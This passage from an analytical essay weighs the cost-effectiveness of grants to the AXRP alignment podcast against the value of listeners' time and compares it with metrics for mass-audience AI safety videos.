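The hour saved must be net of listening time. The median episode lasts 1 hour 47 minutes, so someone who gives it their full attention must learn what would otherwise have taken 2 hours 47 minutes. People who listen while walking or washing up need to learn less, because they give up little working time.

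Only about 8 of the 23 people who rated AXRP in Filan's survey were paid for technical alignment research. If the same proportion held for 400 listeners, about 140 would be professionals, and 28% of them would have to save an hour each, valued at Gleave's $50. This is harder to achieve, but still plausible for a long conversation about work they might otherwise have had to read.

Gleave's figure was meant for stipends. A top-up of $20,000 a year might give a doctoral student between two and eight more productive hours a week, at roughly $50 to $200 an hour. The fund chose those students individually, whereas anyone can download a podcast. Still, the fund could have spent the $1,962 on stipends instead, which would have bought between 10 and 39 hours of research. Gleave also preferred ten researchers who each produce 1.1 units of work to eleven who each produce one, because a bigger field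 spends more time on communication. By that reasoning, a podcast that makes existing researchers a little more productive is worth slightly more than the extra hours of work alone.

The benefits are unlikely to be spread evenly among listeners. Most may save no time, while one researcher might drop a project after hearing a guest explain why a similar approach failed. Saving that researcher one week of wasted work would cover the cost of the episode.

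### Objections

A few hundred listeners is a small audience, and most of them probably worried about AI before they found the show. Bergal was willing to fund projects with small audiences. In the same round as the first AXRP grant, she recommended $71,500 for Anton Korinek's online course on the economics of advanced AI, with a goal of 50 students completing the first run. She thought 50 was probably too few to find anyone who would become really excited about the subject, but she expected the course to run again. AXRP's old episodes likewise remain available to new listeners.

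People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about which research would help, and they are the most likely to use a two-hour discussion of that research. The objection is much stronger if the aim is to bring in newcomers. Professionals in Filan's survey were lukewarm about recommending AXRP to beginners, so the case for the podcast depends mainly on its value to people already in the field.

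It is harder to tell what the grants changed. Filan launched the podcast without the fund's help and might have kept it going without the grants. If he would have made half of the second grant's 12 episodes anyway, each additional episode cost $3,924 and would have to save 78 hours, at Gleave's value of $50 an hour, to cover that cost. If he would have made three-quarters of them anyway, the figures are $7,848 and 157 hours.

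Gleave wrote in the 2021 report that most doctoral students can find money elsewhere, so a grant often just gets them started sooner. Bergal did not discuss this problem in either write-up on AXRP. That was reasonable for the first grant, which covered $5,280 of expenses, but less so for the second, which also paid for Filan's time.

The best reply is that people rarely work unpaid forever. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) counted creators' unpaid hours as a cost in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* for this reason, since a project could otherwise look cheap until its founder asked for a salary. Filan's output dropped in 2022, the last year before the fund paid for his time, which is consistent with this worry. The money also paid for transcripts, which researchers can search for a single answer much faster than they can search a long recording.

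The evidence behind the decisions was thin. Bergal relied on download counts and personal anecdotes for the first grant and made little use of Filan's survey data for the second. In her defence, she had listened to the podcast, whereas a grantmaker can't examine research that hasn't been done yet. A full evaluation of a $23,544 grant could also easily cost more than it is worth. But Filan had already collected the data, and reading a summary would have taken a few minutes.

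Public evaluations are rare throughout the field. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Michaël Trazzi (2025) asked whether anyone published cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety charities as GiveWell does for global health. The researcher Michael Dickens replied that anyone could make such estimates, but they would have to invent inputs that enormously affect the results. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy added that the field moves so fast that estimates soon go out of date. These are good reasons not to calculate how much a podcast reduces the risk of extinction, but a funder should still ask listeners what they learned.

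Finally, the funders, the host and the guests belong to one small community. Two managers recused themselves from the first vote, but the others could still have the same tastes and hear praise from the same few friends. In the discussion Trazzi started, Chen wrote that impressions in this "tight-knit field" spread by word of mouth, and that publishing criticism of people in it takes thick skin. Chen was a former LTFF grantee, one of three people who received $200,000 to build the prediction market Manifold, which was also on Habryka's list of good grants.

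Technical interviews need expert judges, because an outsider would struggle to say whether Filan had asked Kosoy the right questions. But insiders who judge well can still be too generous to people they know. Filan's anonymous survey couldn't fully correct for that, because its respondents came from the same community.

### Compared with mass-audience video

Abramovitch and Chen's estimate is the main public attempt to compare the cost-effectiveness of AI safety communicators. For each YouTube channel, they multiplied views by video length and by the share of a video that people typically watch. They adjusted this for how important the audience is, how well the message comes across, and how closely it matches what the evaluator wants people to hear. They divided the result by cost to get "quality-adjusted viewer-minutes" per dollar. Good channels scored between 150 and 300.

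The audience weight starts at 1 for a person chosen at random from the world's population. Abramovitch and Chen gave technical podcasts a 6. They gave Robert Miles's videos a 12 because nearly everyone they asked named Miles first and several people credited him with their careers in AI safety. The ten channels they assessed did not include AXRP.

Applying their method to AXRP gives about 22 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. This assumes that 400 listeners each hear a third of a median-length episode, and it uses the second grant's rate, the audience weight for technical podcasts, and a score of 0.5 for how well the message comes across, the same score the interview show *Cognitive Revolution* received. To reach 150, AXRP would need an audience weight of just over 40, which is more than three times Miles's but within the range of 0.1 to 100 that Abramovitch considered normal. A funder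 who mainly wants to help working alignment researchers might choose a weight that high, but one who wants to change public opinion would not.

A deeper problem with ranking AXRP this way is that Abramovitch and Chen's metric counts extra listening time as a benefit. The break-even example treats it as a drawback, since a researcher would rather learn the same thing in 30 minutes than in 107. One commenter compared viewer-minutes to the number of bed nets a charity hands out, rather than the cases of malaria it prevents. Dickens thought the hundredth minute probably matters far less to a viewer than the first. Abramovitch answered that people seldom act on very short videos, and that major career changes often take one to three years of exposure to a set of ideas.

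The figures are also shaky. Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos, calculated a score of 389 for the TikTok clips that Abramovitch and Chen had scored at 18, mostly because they had underestimated how long people watched. Miles thought they had understated the cost-effectiveness of his work by a factor of at least 12, partly by leaving out videos on another channel. Trazzi also reported that viewers typically watched only 12% of his most popular podcasts. At that rate, AXRP's score would drop from 22 to about 8. Abramovitch and Chen also had an interest in the subject. Chen noted on Manifund's site that some of the funding platform's most popular projects were AI safety videos. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* used a figure of about 120 unadjusted viewer-minutes per dollar to promote a three-month programme for 20 people.

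Mass-audience video can be very cheap per hour watched when it succeeds. 80,000 Hours reported in December 2025 that its first two long videos had cost about $160,000 and $174,000 and had drawn 8.9 million and 2.7 million views, or $0.11 and $0.39 per hour watched. For AXRP, each hour heard cost at least $2.75 if all 400 listeners finished the episode, and about $8 if they heard a third of it.

But 80,000 Hours guessed that an hour of video was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website, because viewers are less likely to be the people it wants to reach and probably pay less attention. On that guess, the more expensive video cost between about $1.20 and $117 for the equivalent of one reading hour. If an hour of AXRP is worth as much as an hour of reading, its cost falls well inside that range, so we can't tell from this comparison which is better value.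 The video team acknowledged that it had not yet found a measure of its final impact. Large audiences haven't always been good value for 80,000 Hours. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it described cutting back on paid digital advertising and YouTube sponsorships after an internal analysis of their impact.

*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* (Trazzi, 2025) doubts that a single ranking makes sense. Videos can introduce people to a topic, persuade them to act, or inform people already working in the field, and technical podcasts are mostly useful for the last of these. Even among videos with the same goal, audience size can be a poor guide to results. Trazzi's best example of persuasion was a video by the small channel Siliconversations that urged viewers to email their political representatives. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, while a Rational Animations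 video with 1.4 million views seems to have produced far fewer.

Some of the most cost-effective channels in Abramovitch and Chen's ranking earned money from advertising and sponsors, and Abramovitch expected the best work to pay for itself eventually. A show with a few hundred specialist listeners probably can't do that, however useful it is to them. The lack of income makes a grant more likely to matter, but it also removes one sign that people want the show. Abramovitch and Chen had planned to cover podcasts next, but in April 2026 Chen said that Manifund had no further analyses in the pipeline.
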